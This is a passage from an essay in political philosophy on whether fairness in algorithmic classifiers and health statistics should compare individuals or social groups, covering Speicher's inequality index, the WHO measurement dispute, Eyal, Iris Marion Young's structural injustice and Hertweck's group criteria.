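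To apply the index to a classifier, one must decide how much each outcome benefits a person. Speicher and colleagues treat the true outcome as what a person deserves. They assign 1 to a correct decision, 2 to a false positive, which gives a person a good decision they don't deserve, and 0 to a false negative. In the loan example, 182 applicants get 1, 9 approved defaulters get 2, and 9 refused repayers get 0, so the index is 0.045. The between-group part is zero because each group has as many false positives as false negatives, which makes its average benefit 1.

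Now suppose the lender makes the same number of mistakes of each kind but distributes them differently between the groups. All 9 of the repayers it refuses are in group B, and all 9 of the defaulters it approves are in group A. The index is still 0.045 because the list of benefits hasn't changed, but the between-group part rises from zero to 9% of the total.

If a loan counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the original lender's between-group part is also 9% of the total, even though the lender approves group A at twice the rate of group B. The percentage can be misleading because, when a good is all or nothing, most of the inequality is between people who have it and people who don't, and both groups usually contain some of each. The between-group part would reach 100% only if the lender approved everyone in one group and no one in the other.

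The index can also understate harm to minorities. In an example from Speicher and colleagues, two groups make up 70% and 30% of the people with a negative true outcome, and false positives count as harms. The between-group part of the index is 0.06 if the false positive rate is 80% in the larger group and 60% in the smaller one, and 0.04 if the rates are swapped. The gap is 20 points in both cases, but the between-group part is smaller when the minority has the worse rate, because the average person is then better off and the index measures gaps relative to the average. Speicher and colleagues consider sensitivity to group size an advantage over criteria that ignore it.

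### Reducing only the gap between groups

Speicher and colleagues tested the index on COMPAS data for 5,786 defendants, using five features. Among logistic regression classifiers with different cut-offs, the total index reached almost 0.6, while the part between groups defined by race and sex never exceeded about 0.01. The between-group part grew when they also divided defendants by age. Splitting groups further can never reduce this part, and it would equal the total if every person were a separate group.

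They then applied an existing method that reduces only the gap between white and non-white defendants in how often the classifier labels people as risks when they would not reoffend. As they tightened the constraint step by step, the gap shrank, but inequality among white defendants rose almost continuously. Over part of the range, the index for all defendants rose too, and at some settings it was higher than with no constraint.

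A theorem in the same paper compares two classifiers subject to the same accuracy requirement, one that minimises total inequality and one that minimises only the between-group part. If their between-group parts differ, the second classifier must have more inequality within groups and more in total. This is nearly true by definition, since the first classifier has the lowest possible total. The experiment shows that narrowing a gap can make an ordinary classifier worse overall, but the theorem doesn't imply that it always does, because an ordinary classifier may be far from that minimum.

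Whether the rise in total inequality counts against the method depends on a moral assumption, because the total weighs inequality between groups the same as inequality within them. Someone who thinks racial gaps are worse than other gaps could accept a higher total in exchange for a smaller racial gap. Speicher and colleagues allow that there may be reasons to focus on the gap between groups, such as legal ones or ones related to particular social prejudices.

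### The dispute over the World Health Organization's measure

Public health researchers also argued, two decades ago, about whether to compare individuals or groups. In its *World Health Report 2000*, the World Health Organization (WHO) assessed national health systems on five indicators, including health inequality within each country. Researchers normally measured this inequality between social groups, such as people with more and less education. The WHO instead compared individuals, following a proposal by Christopher Murray, Emmanuela Gakidou and Julio Frenk, who worked there. They wanted to measure how health expectancy, roughly the years of healthy life a person can expect, varies across a population.

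Asada and Hedemann (2002) explain in *A Problem with the Individual Approach in the WHO Health Inequality Measurement* that the three researchers wanted to separate how much inequality there is from which inequalities are unjust. The researchers thought that choosing groups in advance mixes the two questions. They also argued that comparing groups hides variation within each group and presupposes what causes poor health.

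Braveman, Krieger and Lynch (2000), in *Health inequalities and social inequalities in health*, replied that researchers use the two approaches to answer different questions. A gap in death rates between people with more and less education doesn't prove that education causes it, but it gives researchers a place to start looking for causes. A figure for variation among individuals leaves them with only the general question of how healthy and unhealthy people differ. They also noted that Murray and colleagues were willing to compare geographical areas, which someone must choose in advance, just as with social groups. They worried that the new measure would displace comparisons between social groups. Few countries routinely monitored social inequalities in health, and governments easily overlook the needs of people with little power when nobody collects the figures.

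In a response printed with the letter, Murray, Gakidou and Frenk denied that they were rejecting research on social groups. They wanted a better description of what such research should explain. Researchers could first measure how health expectancy varies among individuals, then test how much of that variation is explained by income, education or occupation. If researchers measure only the gap between educational groups, they miss any inequality unrelated to education and cannot investigate its causes. Murray and his colleagues agreed that disadvantaged people have worse health on average and said that their approach would capture this.

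This is a good answer as a plan for research, because data on individuals that also record their social position can be used to calculate both kinds of inequality. It is less convincing as a defence of a single figure for each country, because that figure no longer includes anyone's social position.

Asada and Hedemann illustrate the problem with two countries, and the numbers here are added for illustration. In country A, every member of one cultural group can expect 75 healthy years and every member of the other 65, largely because the state discriminates against the second group. In country B, half of each group can expect 80 healthy years and half 60. The standard deviation is 5 years in A and 10 in B, so a measure of variation among individuals ranks A as more equal. That ranking is correct as a comparison among persons, and it takes the ten-year gap in A into account. But A would get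 the same score if the state discriminated against nobody and the gap were unrelated to cultural groups.

Asada and Hedemann also doubt that the WHO's measure could be neutral about values. Measuring how much tree heights vary in different forests doesn't show which forest is better. If the WHO's measure were purely descriptive, it could not help to rank health systems. They infer from the WHO's publications that the organisation regarded inequalities as unjust when people could do something about their causes. People can do something about discrimination by a state, so by the WHO's own standard the measure should have distinguished it from causes that nobody can change.

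According to *Scoping review of the World Health Organization’s underlying equity discourses*, one WHO initiative compared groups from 1995 to 1998, and WHO researchers emphasised individuals from 1998 to 2003. The WHO has since returned to comparing groups, specifically subgroups that differ in social advantage (Bergen, Kirkby and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring of health inequalities to improve health equity*).

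### Unfair in itself, or a useful sign

Eyal (2018), in *Inequality in Political Philosophy and in Epidemiology*, argues that the WHO's return to group comparisons should be a purely practical choice. He thinks gaps between more and less advantaged social groups are well worth measuring, but that only inequality between individuals is unfair in itself.

Eyal argues for focusing on individuals by imagining two islanders on separate islands, one of whom has far fewer coconuts by natural accident. If some coconuts happen to drift from the richer island to the poorer one, Eyal thinks this makes things fairer, even if the islanders have never met. Rawls would disagree, because he ties distributive justice to cooperation. But if Eyal is right, unfairness doesn't require social groups, or even a society.

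Eyal then argues that gaps between groups are not always unfair. Japanese-American women live longer than European-American women, but surely not by oppressing them. If hay fever is more common in leafy, affluent neighbourhoods, that is unfortunate for the residents but not an injustice. These cases refute the view that every gap between groups is unjust, but not the narrower view that a gap is unjust when discrimination causes it. Against the narrower view, he points out that doctors don't treat a stabbing victim before someone equally badly hurt by a falling icicle, so the social cause of an injury doesn't give its victim a stronger claim.

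That seems right about the order of treatment. But the person who was stabbed has a complaint against the attacker, and nobody has a complaint against the icicle. Doctors can ignore this difference because their job is to treat injuries, but an institution that decides which practices to forbid can't.

Eyal also answers the argument that group gaps give individuals unfair chances. Black children in the United States die at higher rates than white children, which seems unfair to every black child before anyone knows which of them will die. He replies that a group's death rate is not each member's risk. A black child with millionaire parents is usually safer than most white children. Each child also belongs to many groups with different rates, so she has no single chance "as a group member".

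This is a good objection to inferring a person's chances from a group average. But the child of millionaires might still be in more danger than she would be if she were white and her family were otherwise the same. That claim about what causes her risk can be true even though she is safer than most white children. Because the claim is about her, it supports Eyal's focus on individuals more than it supports the view that groups matter in themselves.

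Eyal gives several reasons to measure group gaps anyway. The gaps can reveal discrimination, and people who see them as unjust may lose trust in public institutions. They can also help separate choice from circumstance. If nearly all steelworkers smoke, something about their situation probably explains it, so Roemer recommends not holding them responsible for the resulting lung cancer.

His most interesting reason is that group disadvantages accumulate. Suppose there are two goods, each worth 10, and half the population gets each one. If a separate lottery distributes each good, a quarter of people end up with 0, half with 10 and a quarter with 20, and the variance of the totals is 50. If the same half gets both goods because it belongs to a favoured group, everyone has either 0 or 20, and the variance is 100. Anyone who looked at one good at a time would find the same inequality in both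 cases. A person-based theory can therefore detect much of what is wrong with a persistent hierarchy, as long as it adds up everything a person has. It still can't distinguish a society where the people with nothing all belong to one group from one where the same number are spread across all groups.

The development economist Frances Stewart calls inequality between ethnic, religious or similar groups "horizontal", and inequality between individuals or households "vertical". In the wage example, vertical inequality is the same in both cases and horizontal inequality is much greater in the second. Stewart studied horizontal inequality mainly as a cause of violent conflict, and she included inequality in political power and cultural recognition as well as in income. Eyal could accept this, since a gap between groups that makes civil war more likely is a serious problem whether or not it is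 unfair in itself.

### Bad luck for each member

Luck egalitarians can reply to the charge that they can't recognise injustice to groups. Nobody chooses their race or sex, so if belonging to such a group makes someone worse off, that is bad luck for that person, and therefore unfair. Temkin lists having the "wrong" skin colour in a racist society alongside being born into poverty or with a severe disability. Eyal replies similarly to the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argues that social structures limit people's options through the groups they belong to. He agrees that they do, and says this is unjust to the extent that it leaves some individuals worse off than others through no fault of their own.

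This reply explains why it would be wrong for group B to have the three lowest wages, without assuming that groups have interests of their own. It also does not imply that everyone in a group suffers an injustice. In another of Eyal's examples, a town discriminates against Spanish speakers. Latinos there are worse off on average, but a Portuguese-speaking Brazilian may suffer no unfairness.

The reply is less successful at explaining why the second case is worse than the first. Suppose the six people are equally talented and work equally hard. In the first case, a lottery determines their wages, and in the second, employers give the three lowest wages to members of group B. Nobody chose their wage in either case, so all the inequality in both is bad luck. Luck egalitarians consider what each person is responsible for as well as what each person has. But nobody here is responsible for their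 wage, and the six wages are the same in both cases, so luck egalitarians must find the two cases equally unfair. They can rank the first case higher only if some of its inequality results from choice, for instance because Anna preferred an easier job, and that reason has nothing to do with groups.

A luck egalitarian could compare people's prospects instead of their wages. Before the lottery, each of the six could expect 35 euros on average. Under the employers' rule, members of group A could expect 50 and members of group B only 20. This comparison distinguishes the two cases, but Eyal can't use it, because he doesn't think chances are the right thing to equalise. He argues that if the world were deterministic and we knew every cause, each person's chances would coincide with what they get. The six people's prospects would then be 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 euros in both cases, and the difference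 between the cases would disappear. To preserve that difference, a luck egalitarian has to calculate prospects from incomplete descriptions such as "member of group B", as Roemer does with his types, and explain why those descriptions are the right ones.

One could also deny that the two cases contain the same shares. Basti may find it humiliating that employers pay people like him less, while someone who lost a lottery would not feel humiliated. If humiliation makes a life worse, group B is worse off than its low wages alone make it, and a luck egalitarian can object to that too. This will often be true in practice. But the objection then depends on how the members of group B feel, or on what else happens to them, and it would weaken if they had grown used to low wages.

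A government could apply the luck egalitarian remedy by taxing and redistributing wages until each of the six had 35 euros an hour. If only income matters, no unfair inequality would remain, even though employers would still sort workers by group and Berta would still need the government to correct her wage every month. A luck egalitarian can count her insecurity as a further disadvantage and compensate her for it too. Someone who still objects to the employers' rule after full compensation must think it is wrong for a reason other than how well off it leaves each person.

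## Structural injustice and the case for comparing groups

Iris Marion Young thought that comparing persons one by one gives little help in judging whether a disadvantage is unjust when nobody seems to be to blame for it. Such disadvantages interested her more than those that are easy to blame on someone, as when employers reserve the lowest wages for one group.

### Sandy's search for an apartment

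Young's best-known example, from *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003), is Sandy, a white single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. A developer has bought Sandy's building to turn it into condominiums. She doesn't mind moving, because the building is falling apart and she spends more than three hours a day on buses. But most homes near the mall are single-family houses, and the few apartments there are very expensive. The suburban apartments she can afford are mostly on the other side of the city, so she puts her savings into the down payment on a car. She applies for a housing subsidy and learns that the wait is about two years. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom apartment 45 minutes' drive from work. The landlord wants a deposit of three months' rent, which is typical there, but Sandy no longer has the money and may soon be homeless.

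Nobody in the story mistreats Sandy, and one rental agent even goes out of his way to help. Young still thinks she suffers an injustice, because her trouble is neither her own fault nor sheer bad luck. Sandy has a steady job, looks after her children and follows the rules. And anyone could predict that a city with a healthy market economy and no large-scale non-profit housing would have too few decent, affordable homes. The shortage results from the normal actions of renters, home buyers, lenders, brokers, developers, regulators and transport planners.

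The difference between Sandy and someone hit by lightning has to be that other people's actions cause her trouble. It can't be predictability, since we can also predict that lightning will hit some people every year. Young calls this difference in cause very important but says she has no space to defend it. Luck egalitarians would deny that it matters, because neither Sandy nor the lightning victim chose to be worse off.

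Young uses "structure" to mean the rules, routines, resources and physical surroundings that people must take as given when they act, along with the wider results of many people acting on them. A structure exists only because people keep acting in certain ways, and Sandy helps to maintain this one. She wants to live in the suburbs partly because people generally consider them more comfortable than the city. When enough people act on that belief, shops and good schools follow them, the neighbourhoods they leave get worse, and Sandy can't afford the places that she and many others prefer. Old decisions limit her too, because highways and rail lines stay where planners put them.

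Young gives her general definition in *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death. Structural injustice exists when social processes put large groups of people under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while the same processes allow others to dominate or give them a wide range of opportunities. It mostly happens while people and institutions pursue their own aims within accepted rules. Lin and Chen (2022) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society* that each contributing action may seem permissible when considered alone.

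Estlund (2020) uses "the culprit problem" for the question of how something can be wrong without any culprits. Young addresses it by distinguishing two kinds of responsibility. Lawyers usually look for the agent whose action caused a harm, but nobody can say that one couple's purchase of a renovated apartment made Sandy's landlord sell. Young therefore adds a forward-looking responsibility. Everyone who takes part in the process should join with others to change it, and people with more power or privilege should do more. This explains who ought to act, but it doesn't show that Sandy's situation is unjust, since people can also have a duty to help after an earthquake, which isn't an injustice. To call the situation unjust, Young has to add that people produce it together and could together stop. But if they know this and carry on, some of them start to seem like culprits.

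*State Mediated Structural Injustice* (2025), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, questions whether Sandy's case lacks a traceable cause. Young says little about the law, yet some law allowed a landlord to evict a mother of two, and other laws set the welfare support she could get. If these laws are a major cause, part of the responsibility lies with whoever made them. Young's remark that many European countries do more to correct failures in the housing market supports the objection, because it implies that a legislature could have prevented much of the problem. Sandy's case may therefore be a poor example of injustice for which no one in particular is responsible. It is still a good example of injustice that no one intended, since a legislature can pass a bad housing law, or fail to pass a good one, without meaning anyone harm.

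### Social groups, aggregates and people in a queue

Anyone who wants to compare groups has to explain why these groups and not others. The philosopher George Sher argued that there are as many groups as there are combinations of people, so giving only races and sexes a claim to equal treatment would be favouritism. In *Five Faces of Oppression*, a chapter from her 1990 book *Justice and the Politics of Difference*, Young (2014) replies that Sher has confused social groups with aggregates. An aggregate is any set of people who share an attribute, such as their eye colour, the make of their car or the street they live on. A social group differs from at least one other group in its practices or way of life, and its members feel some affinity with one another because of what they share. A shared attribute isn't enough to make people a social group, and it may not decide who belongs to one. Some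 people with fairly light skin, for example, identify as Black because of a shared history and social status.

Young also distinguishes social groups from associations such as clubs and unions. People create or join an association, but they find themselves already in a social group, sometimes because outsiders put them there. In Vichy France, the authorities marked as Jews many people so assimilated that they had no specifically Jewish identity. These people came to see themselves as a group only afterwards.

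By this definition, the people in one of Hedden's rooms are a mere aggregate, whereas races are social groups.

But the definition doesn't fit Sandy. People at risk of homelessness have no common way of life, and most of them probably don't think of themselves as a group. Sandy shares with them a position in the housing market, as someone who rents, earns little and has to live within reach of her job. So in the 2003 lecture, Young describes structures as relations between social positions and says much less about identity. Ferguson (2026), in *Justice and the politics of identity*, finds this shift in Young's work more generally, and thinks it follows from taking seriously that groups are fluid and people have many sides.

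Lyon tries to keep both ideas with a concept Young borrowed from Jean-Paul Sartre. People waiting for a bus form what Sartre called a series. They may have nothing else in common, but they depend on the same timetable, follow the same rules of queuing and might organise if the fare went up. People at risk of homelessness are a series in this sense. Being a woman or belonging to a low caste affects a person much more deeply, because it shapes their upbringing, abilities and expectations from the start. Lyon treats this as a difference of degree, with asylum seekers in Britain somewhere in between. They arrive as strangers from many countries, but law, news coverage and shared campaigns are gradually turning them into a more familiar kind of group.

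If the difference is only one of degree, a comparison is relevant to justice because the positions compared help to explain how people's lives go, not because of identity. This view is easier to defend than the 1990 definition, but it requires more evidence, because anyone who wants to compare two groups must first show that membership has effects.

### Why Young thinks justice is wider than distribution

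Young thinks philosophers pay too much attention to what people have and too little to how institutions work. Rawls made the basic structure the subject of justice, but *Taking the Basic Structure Seriously* (Young, 2006) quotes a passage in which Rawls proposes a standard only for "the distributive aspects of the basic structure of society". Young adds three other matters: how people make decisions, how they divide work, and what their culture treats as normal.

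Young argues that injustice consists mainly of domination and oppression, and she divides oppression into five kinds. Exploitation occurs when one group benefits from another's work. Marginalisation keeps people out of useful roles in society. Powerlessness means taking orders at work and rarely giving any. Cultural imperialism means treating a dominant group's outlook as normal and everyone else's as deviant. Young counts violence as oppression when people have to fear attack simply because of the group they belong to. Each of these can cause an unfair distribution of income, but she thinks none of them is just a matter of distribution.

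A distributive theorist can reply that power and respect are goods too, and that a just society would distribute them fairly. In the 1990 book, Young answers that power is a relation rather than a thing someone can hold. A judge has power over a prisoner only because guards, clerks and many other people carry out the sentence. If we ask only how much power the judge has, we overlook everyone who makes that power possible.

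That seems right about power, but it isn't a decisive objection to theories of distribution. Rawls's principles already cover who can get positions of authority, and a theorist could count freedom from other people's control as one of the goods. Young has a better case on remedies. If the city paid Sandy's deposit, she would have a home, but the next tenant who had spent her savings on a car would face the same problem. To help both of them, the city would have to change the rules on deposits, build more housing or run better buses.

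### From a gap between groups to a structure

Young's essay *Equality of Whom?* (2001) takes the opposite side from Temkin, who thinks that judgements about inequality should compare persons. One can set out its argument in four steps:

1. Whether an inequality is unjust depends largely on what causes it.
2. A gap between two persons doesn't reveal its cause.
3. A gap between social groups that lasts for a long time and appears in many goods probably results from social structure.
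4. To judge which inequalities are unjust, we therefore have to compare groups.

The second step is easy to accept. Anna may earn 10,000 less than Ben because she prefers shorter hours, has been ill, or has a prejudiced employer. Comparing many people helps because causes peculiar to each person tend to cancel out. Suppose incomes follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 20,000 for reasons unrelated to group membership. Two people chosen at random will then be at least 10,000 apart about 72% of the time. But the average incomes of two groups of 10,000 people each will differ by 1,000 or more only about once in 2,500 tries. A gap of 10,000 between the groups would be practically impossible by chance, so something connected with membership would have to cause it.

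A gap between groups need not be caused by a structure, so Young looks for a gap that lasts and appears in several goods. If chance alone decided which of two groups did worse in each of five goods, one of them would do worse in all five about one time in 16. In practice the evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the goods depend on one another. People with low incomes often have worse housing and worse health as a result, so five gaps may have a single source.

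Comparing the same gap across countries can make a structural explanation more plausible. Eyal cites a report on Europe in which 25-year-old men in Estonia with a university-level education could expect to live 17.8 years longer than those who hadn't finished secondary school. In Malta, Norway, Sweden and Italy, the gap was between 3.2 and 5.2 years. Social conditions could explain why the gap is more than three times as large in Estonia, while biology hardly can. Part of the difference, though, may arise because men who leave school early are a smaller and more disadvantaged minority in some countries than in others.

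The last step goes too far if it means that group comparisons are always necessary. Young judges that Sandy suffers an injustice by showing how the housing market produces her situation, without citing any gap between groups. Researchers can also find discrimination directly, for instance by sending a lender pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Group comparisons are most useful when nobody yet knows the mechanism, or when each decision looks reasonable and only the pattern is suspicious. This is enough for Young to show that a theory that never compares groups will miss some injustices.

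### Evidence of injustice or part of it

One can accept all four steps and still think that gaps between groups are only evidence of injustice, as a fever is only evidence of a disease. Eyal takes roughly this view. On a stronger reading, the gap is part of the injustice itself, so a full description of the injustice would have to mention it.

Young's own definition supports a mixture of the two. *Equality of Whom?*, as Eyal quotes it, defines structural inequality as the constraints some people face because of their social positions, compared with people whose positions give them more options or easier access to benefits. This definition compares positions by what people in them are able to do, whereas official statistics usually compare what people end up with, such as years of life or loans.

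Differences in options don't always match differences in results. If one religious group disapproves of debt, its members will have fewer mortgages than their neighbours even if every bank would lend to them. In the earlier example of the husband's signature, approval rates could be equal even though options were not. So on Young's definition, a gap in options between social positions is part of the injustice, and a gap in results is evidence of it.

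Eyal reports that both sides accept that groups matter morally only through their effects on individuals. He could therefore agree that Sandy's lack of options is unfair to her, but deny that its origin in her social position makes it more unfair. Young thinks this origin makes it a structural injustice rather than a misfortune. Their disagreement about groups is therefore about whether a disadvantage that people cause together is a different kind of wrong from one that nobody causes. Young did not defend her answer to this question in the lightning example.

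A gap in results can help sustain an unjust structure as well as being evidence of it. Lyon calls differences in distribution "one indicator and component" of a group's disadvantage. If a group has little wealth because of past segregation, its children may grow up near worse schools, earn less and have little to leave to their own children. The wealth gap is then both a result of the structure and one of the causes that reproduce it. Someone who regards gaps only as evidence of injustice can accept this, because a cause of future injustice is worth removing whether or not it is unjust in itself.

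*Equality*, an essay in the online journal *Political Concepts*, argues that critics of structural inequality often misidentify what is wrong with it. They object that groups stay in the same relative positions, so they recommend affirmative action, investment in education or easier movement between positions. The essay calls this view situational and favors a systemic view, which objects to how the groups deal with each other, for instance when one depends on another or can coerce it. Suppose a city gave every child, whatever their background, the same chance of ending up in Sandy's position. There would be no gap between races, sexes or classes of origin, but landlords would have as much power over their tenants as before. Comparing races, sexes or classes of origin therefore can't reveal everything that Young would call structural injustice, and one would also have to compare tenants with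 landlords.

### Surnames and overlapping groups

Lyon imagines a society where, purely by coincidence, people with surnames from A to M have much higher incomes than people with surnames from N to Z. Many in the second group live in severe poverty within sight of the first group's luxury. Most of us would object to the poverty or to the inequality between persons, but nobody would start a campaign for justice for N to Z surnames. Lyon concludes that a gap between groups matters to justice as a group gap only if group membership helps to explain it.

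Coincidences like this are easy to find. Someone who tried 2,500 arbitrary ways of dividing the 20,000 people in the income example could expect about one to produce a gap of 1,000 or more. Sher's point that there are countless possible groups is therefore a good warning about statistics, even if Young is right that it rests on a misunderstanding of what social groups are.

The case is harder for Young than it first seems, because children usually inherit both a surname and money. A gap between surnames that began by chance could last for generations and spread to education and health, and so meet her test of being long-lasting and appearing in many goods. Inheritance would be the structure at work, but it would hold back poor children equally, whatever their surname. Anyone who compared surnames would therefore be right to suspect a structure but would misidentify the people it disadvantages.

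Suppose that schools hand out scholarships in alphabetical order by surname until the money runs out. Pupils with surnames from N to Z would have a good complaint about how the schools treat people with such names, even though they share no history or way of life and are a mere aggregate by Young's 1990 definition. This supports Lyon's emphasis on causes. It also means that a gap between groups can be unjust even if the members of each group have no shared identity.

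Most people belong to several social groups, and Young accepts that a person can be privileged in one respect and oppressed in another, which is one reason she describes five kinds of oppression and doesn't rank groups by a single measure. But overlapping groups also cause a problem for the inference from gaps to structures. Lyon recalls the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's example of black women who could not use laws against workplace discrimination, because an employer could meet the rules on race through its treatment of black men and the rules on sex through its treatment of white women. As with fairness gerrymandering, someone who compared only races and only sexes might find no gap.

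Investigators therefore need some idea of the cause before they can choose which groups to compare, although the comparison was supposed to help them find the cause. They can work around this circularity by starting from a rough idea, based for example on black women's own reports of how an employer treats them, checking it against the data, and revising the groups.

Other critics object to Young's concept of a group. *Young, Gilbert, and Social Groups* finds her categories arbitrary and inconsistent, and argues that she essentialises some groups, that is, attributes a common nature to members who may have little in common. Her list of oppressed groups gives this some support, since it includes old people alongside women, Jews, American Indians and working-class people, and it is hard to see what way of life all old people share. The article instead recommends the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's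 theory, in which a group consists of people who form a "we". That may be a better account of what groups are, but it would be a poor guide to injustice, because people can be in danger as members of a group before they have any sense of being a "we", as the assimilated Jews of Vichy France were.

Hominh (2024), in *Oppression, Domination, and the Structure of Graded Inequality*, objects to theories that pair each oppressed group with an oppressor group, and proposes a graded ranking instead. This criticism applies only partly to Young, who denies that every oppressed group has an oppressor but thinks that some group is privileged in relation to each one. Such pairs can mislead when there are more than two ranks. Suppose three castes of equal size have average incomes of 60, 30 and 10. Comparing the top caste with everyone else gives 60 against 20, which hides that the middle caste has three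 times the income of the lowest and may want to keep that advantage.

### Do people find gaps between groups more unfair?

Much of the case for comparing groups relies on examples in which a group gap seems worse than an equally large gap between individuals. Leipziger and colleagues tested whether members of disadvantaged groups see it that way. They ran three preregistered priming experiments, with 1,600 participants in India, 1,600 in South Africa and 3,000 in the United States. They brought a kind of inequality to participants' minds and then measured their responses. They expected inequality between groups to seem more unfair than inequality between persons and to provoke stronger feelings of injustice, but found only limited evidence that it does.

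Samples of this size would very likely have revealed a large and consistent difference. Young argued about which inequalities are unjust, not which ones upset people most, so the result doesn't refute her. She would also expect people to overlook structural injustice, because it arises from routines that seem normal. But the result weakens any argument that rests only on an intuition, such as the intuition that it is worse for the three lowest wages to go to one group. Philosophers who find this obvious can't assume that the people in the worse-off group agree.

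Leipziger and colleagues tried to explain why inequality between groups leads to political conflict more often than inequality between individuals does, and they suggest that the cause may be something other than individual feelings of unfairness. In *Group-Based Injustice, but Not Group-Based Economic Inequality, Predicts Political Violence*, Sakstrup and Bartusevičius (2024) compared these two factors across 18 African countries and found that only injustice predicted violence. The two studies are compatible if economic gaps alone seldom make people feel wronged as a group, while other things do, such as how a government treats them. Young would expect a difference like this, since she holds that a gap is unjust because of what produces it.

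### Mandy's loan

*Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (Kasirzadeh, 2022) applies Young's theory to classifiers with a story modelled on Sandy's. Mandy is a low-paid single mother of two in a city where a large technology company is expanding. Its well-paid employees buy up property, rents rise, and Mandy's landlord evicts her so that he can renovate and charge more. She can't afford another home and applies for a bank loan, which an algorithm from the same company now allocates. Under public pressure, the company offers some low-interest loans, and its ethicists make the algorithm satisfy an equality of opportunity criterion. Mandy gets the maximum amount, and the company announces that it has "operationalized social justice".

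Kasirzadeh argues that the fairness of the loan matters little. Rents are still rising, so Mandy will probably pile up debt and end up worse off. The company has softened one effect of the injustice while continuing to cause it. Kasirzadeh concludes that an algorithm's fair distribution has little moral significance unless one also looks at the injustice around it, and warns that companies can use fairness criteria for "ethics washing", or looking ethical without giving up much.

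Some details of the story weaken it as an illustration of Young's theory. Mandy's situation has a fairly obvious culprit. Kasirzadeh describes the company as its key cause, but also calls the injustice structural because nobody need be to blame. Equal opportunity also did less for Mandy than the story suggests. It doesn't entitle any particular person to a loan, and because it concerns only applicants who would repay, it never covered Mandy if she can't repay hers. A lender that cared about its borrowers would have had reason to refuse her, or to offer different terms, even if it knew nothing about structural injustice.

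Developers of fairness criteria can also reply that no criterion was meant to settle whether a housing market is just. Accurate scales are worth having in a shop even if the price of its bread is extortionate. Kasirzadeh partly agrees, describing distributive and structural justice as "complements to each other, not competitors". The paper's objection applies most strongly to the press release, in which the company presents one equal error rate as social justice. This is misleading in the same way as a shop citing its accurate scales as proof that it treats customers justly.

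The story also does not show that the problem lies beyond distributive justice. The company's expansion moves wealth from tenants to property owners, which is a central concern of theories of distribution, and Rawls would judge the rules on property and housing before any single loan. The criterion covers only one lender's decisions. Replacing it with a criterion that compares persons would not help, because Mandy could get the same loan as every similar applicant and still have nowhere affordable to live.

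Kasirzadeh recommends that the people who build and own such systems take on the forward-looking responsibility Young describes, according to their power, privilege, interest in changing the structure and ability to organise with others. For a programmer, this can mean acting as a citizen as well as choosing a good criterion. The advice is sensible, but a programmer cannot use it to tell whether a given classifier makes the structure better or worse.

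Lin and Chen come closer to that by following a medical system through its development. They use "structural injustice" a little more broadly than Young, to include undeserved burdens such as exploitation as well as domination. In the United States, research on cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, receives 3.4 times as much funding per patient as research on sickle cell anaemia, which is about as severe and mostly affects black people. Funding and the supply of digital records influence which diseases developers work on. If they build a tool that predicts complications of cystic fibrosis, they can check that its error rates are the same for black and white patients, but this will not reveal that nobody has built a similar tool for sickle cell anaemia.

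## Attempts to state structural injustice in a fairness criterion

Some researchers think fairness criteria can capture part of what Young described, provided they compare the right things. They disagree about which things to compare, and they use "structural injustice" in different senses, most narrower than Young's.

### Departures from a just distribution

Hertweck and colleagues observe that no real decision-maker distributes anything exactly as a theory of justice requires, so some people get more or less than they should under that theory. Hertweck and colleagues call it a structural injustice when these departures systematically disadvantage one group, and they think group fairness criteria are tests for it.

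The proposed test has two steps. The first is to check, person by person, whether the distribution fits the chosen theory perfectly. The second is needed only if the fit is imperfect, and it measures how far the distribution is from the ideal and, separately, whether the departures fall more heavily on some groups than on others.

In their example of biased grading, every student deserves a B, but the teacher gives everyone in group 2 a C. Suppose there are 95 students in group 1 and 5 in group 2, and a B counts as 3 points and a C as 2. The variance of the grades is less than 0.05, so someone who looked only at inequality among persons might call the grading nearly just, even though the group averages are a full grade apart. If a bank clerk decides loan applications by tossing a coin, equally deserving applicants get very different results, but their group has no influence on the result.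 So a measure of inequality among persons cannot replace a measure of inequality between groups, or vice versa.

It is tempting to turn a theory about persons into a group criterion by replacing "person" with "group" and "share" with "average share". Hertweck and colleagues show with an example that this goes wrong for sufficiency. Suppose people need 10 units of food to survive:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
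|---|---|---|
| 95 members have | 10.1 units each | 9.9 units each |
| 5 members have | 2 units each | 20 units each |
| Average | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| Share with enough | 95% | 5% |

Under a rule that every group's average must reach 10, group 2 would pass, although almost everyone in it starves, and group 1 would fail. Hertweck and colleagues instead compare the share of each group that has enough. Applying maximin to group averages fails too, because the worst-off people may belong to a group with a high average. They therefore look at the worst-off 5% and ask either whether members of each group are equally likely to be among them, or whether the worst-off 5% of each group fare equally well. These criteria can still lead to levelling down, so Hertweck and colleagues also allow minimum rates, such as a rule that 80% of every group must have enough.

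For equality, the criterion compares the groups' averages, which doesn't quite match the account it is based on. Suppose everyone in group A earns 35 euros an hour, while half of group B earns 10 and the other half 60. Both averages are 35, so the criterion is met, even though every departure from equality is in group B and half its members earn less than they should. One could fix this by counting the people in each group who fall short.

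Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a similar problem inside a model. One feature may work to a group's advantage and another to its disadvantage, so that the two biases cancel out in the approval rates. To detect this, Ferrara and co-workers train a second model to predict people's group from explanations of the first model's decisions. If its predictions are better than chance, the first model treats the groups differently.

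A more serious difficulty with the deviation account is that its verdict depends on what the chosen theory says people are due. If everyone who would repay is due a loan, the lender in the loan example wrongly refuses 10% of the repayers in each group, and on this account there is no structural injustice. If every applicant is due a loan, the lender wrongly refuses 40% of group A and 70% of group B. A lender that approved exactly the people who would repay would satisfy the first theory completely, so the test would end at its first step, even if past discrimination had made group B's members less able to repay.

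Hertweck and colleagues could reply that the theory is then at fault. Someone who thinks that applicants shouldn't suffer for the effects of discrimination can choose a theory that includes this principle, and the perfect lender will then fail the criterion. But somebody has to recognise the injustice before the criterion can detect it. Hertweck and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They note that they use "structural injustice" differently from Young, to cover only what the data from a decision system can reveal, and they agree with Kasirzadeh that satisfying a statistical criterion doesn't prove that a system is just.

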